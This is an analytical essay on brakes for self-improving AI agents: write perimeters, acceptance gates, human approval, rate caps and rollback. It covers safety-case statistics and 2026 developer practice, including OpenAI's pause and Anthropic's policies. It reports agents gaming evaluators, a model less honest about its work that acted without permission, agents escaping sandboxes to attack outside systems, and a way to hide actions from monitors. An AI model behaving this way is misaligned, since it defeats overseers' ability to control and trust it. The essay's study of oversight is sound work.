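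To keep approval as a barrier, the company has to choose which changes need it. The Infinity Machine sends a change to a person only if it raises the score by more than 0.3. This is a sensible way to catch gaming, since a sudden large gain may come from a loophole. But an edit that weakens a safeguard and raises the score by 0.02 would go through without review. The threshold is also untested, because the only self-written change that reached the gate gained much less than 0.3.

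It would be better to choose which changes to review by what they affect, using the engineer's existing list of sensitive changes, such as those to permissions and credentials. If 20 of the 500 changes are on the list, the engineer can read all 20. The write perimeter can enforce this review by blocking the agent from editing those files until somebody approves its request. But this method can miss harmful changes that aren't on the list, such as the edit that told an assistant to check the account only when in doubt.

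The company might use several models as reviewers instead, but copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. In an experiment in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, 30 agents from one family of models tried to fix 55 real software bugs. More than half of the agents failed on 23 of the bugs (42%), so a majority vote would have failed on those too. The agents were fixing bugs, not reviewing changes, so this is only weak evidence about reviewers. But it is a reason to measure how often reviewers fail together before treating 30 approvals as stronger evidence than one.

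Approval can fail without anyone noticing. If an engineer approves 99% of changes, either the agent is very good or she has stopped reading carefully, and you can't tell which from the approval rate alone. The company could check whether she is reading carefully by inserting a few changes it knows are harmful. Approval also requires some cooperation from the agent whenever the engineer relies on its summary instead of reading the change itself.

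### An order of importance

Gong and colleagues discuss governance in terms of modification boundaries, independent verification and authorisation, provenance, and recovery. Boundaries correspond to the write perimeter, verification to the acceptance gate, authorisation to approval, and recovery to rollback. The list also includes provenance, which the company lacks, but leaves out capacity limits and caps on spending and rate. Their omission fits the view that these brakes mainly support the others, though it doesn't make them useless.

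In the table, "theorem" means a proof supports the entry under stated assumptions, and "experiment" means someone observed it in a running system. The other entries are judgements about a coding agent with access to customers' data.

| Brake | Works without the agent's cooperation? | Would failure be noticed? | Can the damage be undone? | Lost improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write perimeter | Yes, if enforced from outside; rules inside a fully rewritable program have no such protection (theorem) | Tampering yes, gaps often not (judgement) | Often not, since other brakes may fail too (judgement) | Small if it covers only grading and permissions; the fixed strategy list held some searches back (experiment) |
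| Acceptance gate and evaluator | Only as far as the evaluator is hard to game (experiment) | Often late, because the score rises (experiment) | Depends on the harm (judgement) | Can be large, because reliable tests reject many small gains (theorem) |
| Human approval | Mostly, if the engineer reads the change itself (judgement) | Poorly, unless the company plants test cases (judgement) | Often not, for the changes that need it (judgement) | Large if it covers everything, small if it covers a short list (judgement) |
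| Spending and rate cap | Yes, if the agent can't reach the account or the counter (judgement) | Yes, in bills and logs (judgement) | Money no, but the loss is limited (judgement) | Set by the company; it blocked the one self-written gain (experiment) |
| Rollback | Yes, if the archive is read-only (judgement) | Yes, if the company practises restoring versions (judgement) | Software usually, outside effects not (judgement) | Almost none (judgement) |
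| Capacity limit | Yes, if the agent can't edit the limit (theorem) | Poorly, because task scores can stay high (judgement) | Usually, by restoring a smaller version (judgement) | Potentially large, since useful tools add capacity (judgement) |

No theorem or experiment ranks the six brakes, so the order below is also a judgement. It is based on what the company would lose by removing each brake while keeping the other five.

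1. The write perimeter comes first, because without it an edit could remove any of the others. This part of the order has the best support. The two-gate rule and the statistical gates all assume that the agent cannot change the gate or its evaluator.
2. The acceptance gate and its evaluator come next. Every change passes through them, and the experiments show that agents find their weaknesses quickly. If the company has money to spend on only one brake after the perimeter, it should spend it on better tests for harm.
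3. Human approval is third, but only for changes that could do permanent damage. For the rest, a good gate with regular inspections probably protects the company as well as a tired reviewer would.
4. The rate cap is fourth, because it keeps approval feasible and limits how much the agent builds on a mistake. The spending cap alone would rank lower.
5. Rollback is fifth because it acts after the harm, when the most serious damage may already be permanent. It is so cheap that there is hardly ever a reason to give it up.
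6. The capacity limit is last, despite having the most exact theorem behind it. The known bounds are too loose to tell the company how large its harness may safely grow, and a larger harness is not in itself a harm. A simple size limit is still useful for keeping the harness short enough to read.

This order would change for a different agent. If the coding agent worked on public data in a sealed container and could send nothing out, almost all its mistakes would be reversible, so rollback would move up to third place and approval would drop. For a robot that works near people, approval and the rate cap would matter more, and the company should add a limit on force or speed that the robot's software cannot change.

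## What evidence would justify relaxing a brake?

People who run nuclear plants and other dangerous systems often justify their decisions with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how researchers adopted this method for AI. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case has four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives set how much risk is acceptable, and the scope defines the system and setting the case covers.

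A year without accidents is evidence, but it becomes part of a safety case only when someone explains why that year should predict the next. Feakins and colleagues also treat a safety case as something the operator maintains for as long as the system runs, which matters a great deal for a system that rewrites itself every night.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. For the software company's coding agent, they would be roughly as follows.

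- Inability: the agent has no way to reach customers' passwords.
- Control: the agent could reach them, but the gate and the permission layer would stop it from misusing them.
- Trustworthiness: the agent could get past those measures, but it wouldn't.
- Deference: a credible AI adviser judges the agent safe, and the company relies on that judgement.

The company should argue from inability wherever it can, because a file permission still holds after the agent has changed.

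### A case for going without approval

Suppose the company wants to let its agent's changes go live without an engineer's approval but keep the other five brakes. It would have to establish six claims in its safety case.

1. The case covers a defined set of changes, made by a named model with a fixed list of tools and permissions.
2. The agent cannot alter the gate, the tests, the logs or its own permissions.
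3. The gate stops the harmful changes that the engineer now stops.
4. All the changes that pass the gate carry, together, no more than a stated total risk.
5. If a harmful change does go live, somebody will notice and reverse it before it does more than a stated amount of damage.
6. The company knows which events would invalidate the case, such as a new model or a new tool, and approval returns automatically when one of them occurs.

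Inspecting the code can support the second claim. A proof may also help, but it covers only the property that people wrote down. To test the third claim, the company can submit changes that the engineer rejected in the past and see whether the gate stops them. The fourth claim is the hardest to support because it concerns events that should almost never happen.

### How many clean tests are enough?

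If a version causes harm with probability p in each test, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean tests, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Scrivens's first safety evaluation of a language model used ten hostile prompts. Ten clean tests would let the company rule out only failure rates above 26% with the same confidence.

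Suppose the company accepts a total risk of 1% over 1,000 changes, which would take nearly four years at five changes a week. Each change can then add a risk of at most about one in 100,000, so each new version needs about 300,000 clean tests. At ten cents a test, that costs $30,000 per change and $30 million for all 1,000.

Even the figure of 300,000 tests assumes that one test covers everything a version does while it is live. If a version fixes 200 bugs before the next one replaces it, and each test covers one bug, the company needs 60 million tests. A single failure also raises the requirement from 300,000 tests to about 474,000.

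The requirement also blocks many versions that are safe enough. A version with a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of passing 300,000 tests. To have a 90% chance, a version would need a failure rate of about one in 2.8 million, 28 times lower than the company asked for.

The formula also holds only if the tests are independent, which they rarely are. The company might produce its 300,000 tests by varying 300 basic scenarios 1,000 times each. Variations on one scenario tend to pass or fail together. If the correlation between them is even 0.1, the 300,000 tests are equivalent to about 3,000 independent ones, by a standard correction from survey statistics. A clean result would then rule out only rates above one in 1,000, which is 100 times too weak.

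This is worse when the agent keeps changing, because the count starts again with every change. Tests of one version are evidence about the next only if the company can show that the change didn't affect the tested behaviour. If the agent learns from the results, later versions may pass because they suit the tests, while false acceptances continue to add up.

So testing alone can't support the fourth claim at this level of risk, but it could support a looser limit. For changes whose worst effects the company can fully reverse, a 1% chance of harm per change might be acceptable, and 300 independent tests would be enough to show that. This is another reason to keep requiring approval for changes that could do permanent damage.

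### A clean record with the brake on

The company's agent has made 520 changes in two years without doing any harm, but the engineer selected those changes, so they aren't a fair sample of what the agent would do without approval. If she also turned down eight proposals that would have done harm, the agent would have caused eight accidents without her, or about one for every 66 changes. Even a fair sample of 520 harmless changes would rule out only accident rates above about one in 170.

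The rejected proposals are therefore better evidence than the live record, but they are not enough. They came from a harness that the engineer had kept in good condition. Without her, a harmful change would stay in place and the agent would build on it. Her rejections may also have taught the agent what not to propose, and it would lose that feedback if she stopped reviewing.

More direct evidence has to come from running the agent without the brake where it can do no damage. The company could make a sealed copy of its systems with invented customers, start the agent there from the current harness, and let its changes take effect without approval. The engineer would read them afterwards. If the agent adopts 40 changes in eight weeks without harm, the company can rule out a rate of harmful changes above about 7%. Running a hundred copies would lower that bound to about one in 1,300 if their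 results were independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. And if the agent can tell a test from real work, its good behaviour in tests may not be evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Evidence about one version may also fail to carry over to the next. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI discovered this in testing and cancelled the release. People trained GPT-6.1 Astra, so this isn't a case of an agent rewriting itself, but it shows that a more advanced version can be less safe than the one before it, even when its developer is trying to prevent that.

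### Letting a model approve the changes

The company could hand approval to a second model instead of dropping it. This needs fewer tests because the risk is the product of two larger rates. If at most one in 1,000 proposals is harmful, and the reviewing model misses at most 1% of harmful proposals, then at most one proposal in 100,000 is both harmful and approved. To show this, the company would need about 3,000 proposals that the engineer has read and found harmless, plus 300 harmful ones that the model has caught. That is about a hundredth of the 300,000 tests that each version needed before.

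The weak point is the 300 harmful proposals, because somebody has to invent them or take them from past incidents, and the harm that matters most may be of a kind nobody has thought of. The engineer's part is also slow. At 25 proposals a week, she would need more than two years to read 3,000, and by then the agent that made the first ones would long since have been replaced.

This is a modest form of the argument from deference. Clymer and colleagues reserve that argument mainly for AI systems much more powerful than today's, whose safety people may be unable to judge. Handing over safety research as a whole raises the same difficulty, because people can test an AI adviser only on questions they can answer, and they would most want its help with the others. A company that replaces its engineer with a model is in a better position, because the engineer can still read a random sample of the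 model's decisions and see how often she disagrees. The company should keep her checking these samples for as long as her judgement is better than the model's on the changes that matter.

### What published studies report

Under human approval, a reviewer checks each change separately. A company that removes this step has to trust the process that produces the changes, so it needs evidence about that process and not only about the resulting agent. Published research contains little evidence about the process.

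In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) recorded the kinds of evidence reported in each of 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. (This is a different Chen from the one who led the survey of 1,250 papers.)

| Evidence | Studies that report it |
|---|---|
| Some test of the final system beyond the tasks used to develop it | 81 of 90 (90%) |
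| A test on tasks that played no part in choosing changes | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Two or more full runs of the loop, each tested in this independent way or close to it | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Among studies claiming a better improvement procedure, a fair comparison of the old and new procedures | 4 of 26 (15%) |

The true figures for the product tests are probably lower. An AI assistant did most of the first coding, and on a random sample it disagreed with a human coder 177 times. A third reader, who didn't know who had assigned which code, sided with the human in 174 of those cases. After these corrections, only 45% of the self-improvement studies in the sample had a test on unused tasks, and 14% had repeated runs. The counts cover only what the papers report, and the search found only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or something close to it.

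Chen, Zhu and Zheng explain why a test that also guides the loop is poor evidence. Suppose no proposal is better than the original agent, but each test score contains some random error. A gate that accepts every new record score will accept about four of 99 useless proposals, and the final score will average about 2.5 standard deviations above the original's. If the standard deviation is three percentage points, the agent will seem to have improved by 7.5 points. Real loops will differ because this calculation assumes independent errors, but it shows that a rising score and a list of accepted changes can both come from luck.

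Testing on unused tasks doesn't help if the grader makes the same mistakes as the judge that guided the loop. In one experiment, a model learned from its own judge. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. In another experiment, a robot's changes passed replays, trials on new scenes and a held-out task, but the robot never succeeded at its target task in 123 rounds. The program that judged whether the arm had reached an object drew a sphere around the target, and the robot had learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

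The fair comparison in the last row of the table could also be useful for safety. Researchers give an old and a new improvement procedure identical copies of one system and the same budget, then test the results. In one study, the new procedure added 7.2 points and the old one 4.9. In another, the final scores were almost the same, 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers called the result inconclusive. The software company could have last year's agent and this year's agent each propose changes to the same harness, and count the harmful ones. If the newer agent proposes more harmful changes, the old record of approvals is no longer a good guide.

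These figures come from an audit of claims that systems had improved, not that they had stayed safe. Researchers have good reason to back up claims of improvement, so evidence of safety may well be scarcer.

### Tests written in advance

A company that wants to relax a brake is also likely to want its tests to succeed. To prevent anyone from moving the pass mark after seeing the result, *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) requires developers to write the acceptance tests for a new capability before they build it. The tests are programs that return pass or fail, and every later change must also pass them.

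Soni applied the method to Antahkarana, an open-source system for running agents. Each action an agent takes requires a single-use token, which a component called the control ring issues after approving that specific action. A checker examined all 291 reachable states of a simplified model of this mechanism and found none in which an agent acted without a token.

Soni then broke the model on purpose, for example by adding a way around the control ring, to test whether the checker would notice. It found that fault in four steps and two others in five and eight. The company should test any evidence it plans to rely on in the same way, because a pass is only meaningful if the check can detect faults. Real failures are useful for this too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the records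 through its new monitoring system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, although OpenAI built the system after it knew what had happened.

Antahkarana may make its own policy stricter without approval, but a person has to approve any change that makes it looser. The system itself determines whether a change tightens or loosens the policy, so the agent can't mislabel it. The system also closes any proposal whose actual effects differ from the predicted ones. In a demonstration, it lowered the risk score at which it notifies a person from 0.80 to 0.59, and the change took effect automatically.

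This rule is a sensible default, but stricter is not always safer. A lower threshold means more notifications, and an engineer who gets too many may stop reading them. A system that can only tighten itself will also tend to block more and more useful work, until people come under pressure to loosen it. The rule then leaves the decision to a person without specifying what evidence she should ask for. For that decision, the more useful part of Soni's method is writing the tests first. Before a trial without approval, the company could write down which results would make it keep the brake.

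Soni's results are weaker evidence than they appear. The system blocked all 432 attacks in one test, but that rules out only success rates above 0.7%, even if the attacks were independent. The core safety properties held unchanged through six further releases, but that record is consistent with a 39% chance that the next release breaks something. Soni accepts that the record doesn't prove anything about future releases, that the exhaustive checks leave out the learned parts of the system, and that all the results come from his own tests. He has announced a challenge for outside attackers but reports no results from it.

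### Relaxing a brake in stages

Relaxing a brake in stages produces evidence that no test beforehand can provide. The company removes the brake for a few low-risk changes, watches what happens, and removes it for more changes only if the results are good. The process might have four stages.

1. The agent works without approval in a sealed copy of the company's systems.
2. In the live system, a random half of the changes to bug-fixing advice skip approval, and the engineer reads them within a week.
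3. All changes to bug-fixing advice skip approval, and she reads a sample.
4. The company considers another group of changes, starting again from the first stage.

The half should be chosen at random. If the agent or the engineer chose which changes skip approval, they would probably pick the easy ones, and good results on those would be weak evidence about the rest. With random selection from the same agent's changes in the same weeks, approval is the only systematic difference between the two groups.

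The company should relax one brake at a time. If it dropped approval and also raised the rate cap from five changes a week to 50, the engineer would have ten times as many changes to read afterwards, and nobody could tell which decision had caused a problem. It should also compare each stage with the original arrangement, because small steps can each look harmless compared with the one before. Testing the system with each remaining brake switched off in turn, as So and colleagues did with safety rules, would show whether the safety margin is shrinking.

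*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar case with a model built for long-running tasks. Limited use by OpenAI's own staff revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. This supports both halves of the method, since real use revealed problems that tests had not, and OpenAI could act on them because the release was small and reversible.

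OpenAI's broader procedure also has stages. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's behaviour, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access to more of the world, safety depends more on the model's own good behaviour. So evidence that was enough for one stage isn't automatically enough for the next, because isolation may have prevented harm that the model would otherwise have caused.

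Relaxing approval in stages protects least against rare, permanent harm. If one unapproved change in 1,000 leaks a password, a stage of 200 changes has an 82% chance of ending without a leak. The company would then extend the arrangement with too much confidence, and restoring approval after a leak would be too late. For changes to credentials, network access and permissions, the company would need an argument from inability before the first live stage. If it had one, approval would matter much less.

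### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any such training run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

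The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that OpenAI's guidelines cover training but not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. They include safeguards against rewarding a model for cheating, repeated attacks on the company's own test environments to find gaps, and unalterable records of the agents' actions. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are in a test, and set a level at which training may not go ahead.

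Some of the organisational rules fit the coding agent well. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers review each safety case, and any of them can veto the run. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, such as producing training data or grading other models. This tracing would supply the provenance that the software company's six brakes lack.

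These rules make it harder for one enthusiastic manager to relax a brake. But everyone who writes the case or can veto it works for the company that wants the training run, much as Soni evaluates his own system. An outside reviewer with access to the evidence would make the case more convincing, especially when the company has much to gain from a favourable answer.

thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry is that a list of known risks leaves out the unknown ones. A more practical suggestion is to count an attempt at harm as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. For a decision about relaxing brakes, this seems essential. A company that counts only successful break-outs will have the cleanest record when its brakes are working hardest, and it may take that record as a reason to remove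 them.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. A central service could cut off a job's access to the model. The software company could do the same on a small scale by having its gate check for a valid safety case before accepting any change the engineer hasn't approved. If somebody swapped the model or added a tool, the safety case would lapse and the next change would wait for the engineer's approval.

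## What are AI developers doing about the brakes in 2026?

The software company's agent can rewrite its harness overnight. At a company that builds frontier models, the most capable of their time, the improvement loop involves people and takes longer. Researchers use the current model to write code and run experiments, use a large computing budget to train a new model, and then use the new model to help build the next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

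People still direct and review this work. A company can also pause training, promise to act when its models cross a capability threshold, or give outside evaluators access. All of these are brakes, but the company writes most of the rules behind them and can rewrite them, unlike the coding agent, which can't edit its own gate.

### Promises to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic loosened one of its main brakes, a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules about the safeguards it needs as its models improve. Semafor reported that version 3.0 of the policy dropped the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

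A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company pauses and its rivals carry on, the world may get much the same models a little later from less careful developers. But a company is most tempted to skip safeguards when competition is close, so the exception covers the cases where a promise to pause would have mattered most.

The policy now comes with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. One goal, due by 1 January 2027, was to build an internal method for finding ways around the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed on 6 October. The page also archives goals that the company has meaningfully changed, so outsiders can see the changes, although they can't stop them.

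In its June essay, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that society and alignment research could keep up. Anthropic added that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree, a condition quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't believe the call was genuine and saw "zero chance" of a slowdown. He said Elon Musk would never slow down.

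He was too confident, at least about what Musk would say. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in September, Musk's SpaceXAI supported him, as did OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. A company can support a slowdown without slowing down, so what the companies did is better evidence.

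### OpenAI's 11-day pause

During 2026, agents at more than one developer escaped the environments meant to contain them, and some attacked outside systems. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

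Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI then patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed training with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

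OpenAI tightened one brake, the limit on what its agents could reach, before relaxing another, the pause. This is much better than restarting after a few quiet weeks, because the agents' attacks tested the tighter limit directly.

However, OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. There may still be routes that take effort to find, and others that the monitors would detect only once an agent was using them. In the second case, safety depends on somebody responding to the alert in time.

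The evidence is also mostly OpenAI's own. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research and METR, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

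### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

OpenAI paused in response to an incident. But research can speed up without causing one, so a company has to decide beforehand how much acceleration should make it act. Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that it concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

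From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving, with access to staff, training data and the results of unreleased models. It concluded that by October 2026 the models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the estimated speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

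METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic to AI, though it calls that figure very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That statement does not cover the computing power researchers use for experiments, and outsiders would need to see more of the evidence to know how much that contributed.

The split matters because the threshold is a doubling of the pace due to AI alone. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was, short of a doubling. Total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast for AI's share to amount to a doubling. That figure is well inside the confidence interval, so the measurement can't show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

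METR says the estimate could be too high or too low. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress during the baseline period may have been unusually slow. But the estimate might miss further speedups from automating more research tasks. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers this very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

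The answer also depends on which models are counted. Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, gave lower estimates than METR because they left out newer internal models. thezvi reports the figure for Opus 5.5 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Infobae reports the one for Haiku 5.5. Zinner quotes Anthropic's verdicts on its threshold, which changed quickly in November, when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

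| Where the estimate or verdict appeared | Estimate or verdict |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times the earlier pace |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR's study, 5 November | 1.9 times on the index, about 2 overall |
| First amended share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| Mythos 5.2 system card, 9 November | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
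| Second amended prospectus, 10 November | Anthropic has met it, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Zinner points out that the last two entries can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR had already interpreted the study and Anthropic's policy to mean that the company was over the threshold.

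Anthropic was right to base its decision on a forecast. If it had waited for measurements to prove a doubling, its researchers might already have been working at that pace for months. But the result depends on whether Anthropic applies the threshold to its newest released model or to its plans, which leaves the company a lot of discretion. It chose the more cautious reading this time, and the threshold doesn't require it to do so again.

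Staff told METR that AI advances research mainly by helping people, not through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that such contributions would soon play a larger role. As long as people choose the experiments, self-improvement can go only as fast as they make decisions. Full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without people, would remove that limit. Amodei thinks models could become capable of it in the near future.

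### What outside evaluators can see

Anthropic's risk reports have needed outside correction at least twice. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its case about AI research. The case drew on a survey of how staff used a model, and METR thought the survey gave little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. In November, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration". This understatement made a threshold look further away than it was.

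METR doesn't accept payment for its work, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the November study, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR accepts that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

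McCandlish has a point, since publicly explaining how to accelerate AI research could do harm. But the redactions concern an important question, whether the pace will keep rising. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this, having changed its mind several times during the study, and thezvi complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. A second evaluator with the same access could check the reasoning without publishing the details.

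A one-off study also goes out of date quickly when the pace is changing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) therefore committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with ongoing access much like an employee's. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. By late November, Anthropic had begun working with some embedded evaluators. METR's study of research speed was separate from this work.

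OpenAI made the same commitment, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Thezvi thinks neither company is providing the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to hide. Even with full access, an evaluator in the role Amodei describes would be more like an inspector than an acceptance gate. The evaluator could report a broken promise, but somebody else would have to stop the training run.

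### Fourteen days between models

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. He recommends a longer wait of 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may extend its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Making every model wait before it helps with its successor works much like the rate cap on the coding agent. The loop can complete at most 26 rounds a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

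The wait has little effect on ordinary research because researchers can still use the previous model. Suppose the previous model makes them twice as fast as they would be without AI, and the new one would make them 2.2 times as fast. In 14 days with the previous model, they do work that would take 12.7 days with the new one, so they lose a little over a day. If the new model would make them ten times as fast, they lose about 11 days. The rule therefore slows research most when a new model brings a sudden jump, which is when people most need time to examine it.

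Whether 14 days is enough depends on what people have to do in that time. OpenAI needed 11 days to attack its own environments and fix the problems it found. METR's study took 78 days, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. However, METR was examining a whole research programme rather than a single model. The rule also needs to define a new model. Otherwise, a company that updates one model every few days could claim it never has a new one.

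In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a stricter rule, under which the lab with the top-ranked model would not use it for frontier research at all, but everyone else could (quoted in Willison, 2026). He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. This doesn't follow, because a rival could use the top model to build a better one. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement and would prefer to open it to as many people as possible. He objected that Anthropic wanted a slowdown while using its own best model for frontier research, and a 14-day wait only partly answers that objection.

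Anthropic tightened other brakes too. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. It also delayed pre-training, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei says no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted this delay.

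Anthropic is moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Before it uses major new algorithms in training, it is also checking whether they are safe and can be monitored, which is in effect an acceptance gate for research ideas.

A six-week delay matters when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. It is less clear what will end the delay. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. OpenAI's agents at least provided a test the repairs could fail. Anthropic's condition would be stronger if the company published its criteria before January.

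### Slowing down or stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop development if it no longer believed powerful AI could be built safely.

He favors slowing down because he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

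thezvi objects that Amodei explains neither why he thinks safe development is possible nor how he would find out if it weren't. thezvi also wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The answer would clarify the disagreement. If the main obstacle is that rivals would carry on, an agreement that people could verify would remove it. If Amodei thinks that the benefits justify continuing in any case, then no agreement would change his mind, and the argument is really about how large the risk is.

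Anthropic's investors have their own reasons to want the self-improvement loop to continue. In its share prospectus, as thezvi reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. Yet in September Amodei wrote that self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". thezvi also concluded that, apart from embedded evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay and the waiting period have since gone further than that, but both are voluntary, and Anthropic may find them hard to keep after telling investors it needs self-improvement to compete.

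A law would take that decision away from the company. Mathur reports that Amodei wants to require developers to assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and to let regulators block either step. The law would also make his 90-day waiting period compulsory. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the waiting period's purpose as preventing a model from moving on to its own successor without human intervention. This is close to a ban on self-improvement without human approval, but a wait only creates time for approval, and the loop can continue without it if nobody has to examine the model before the 90 days are up.

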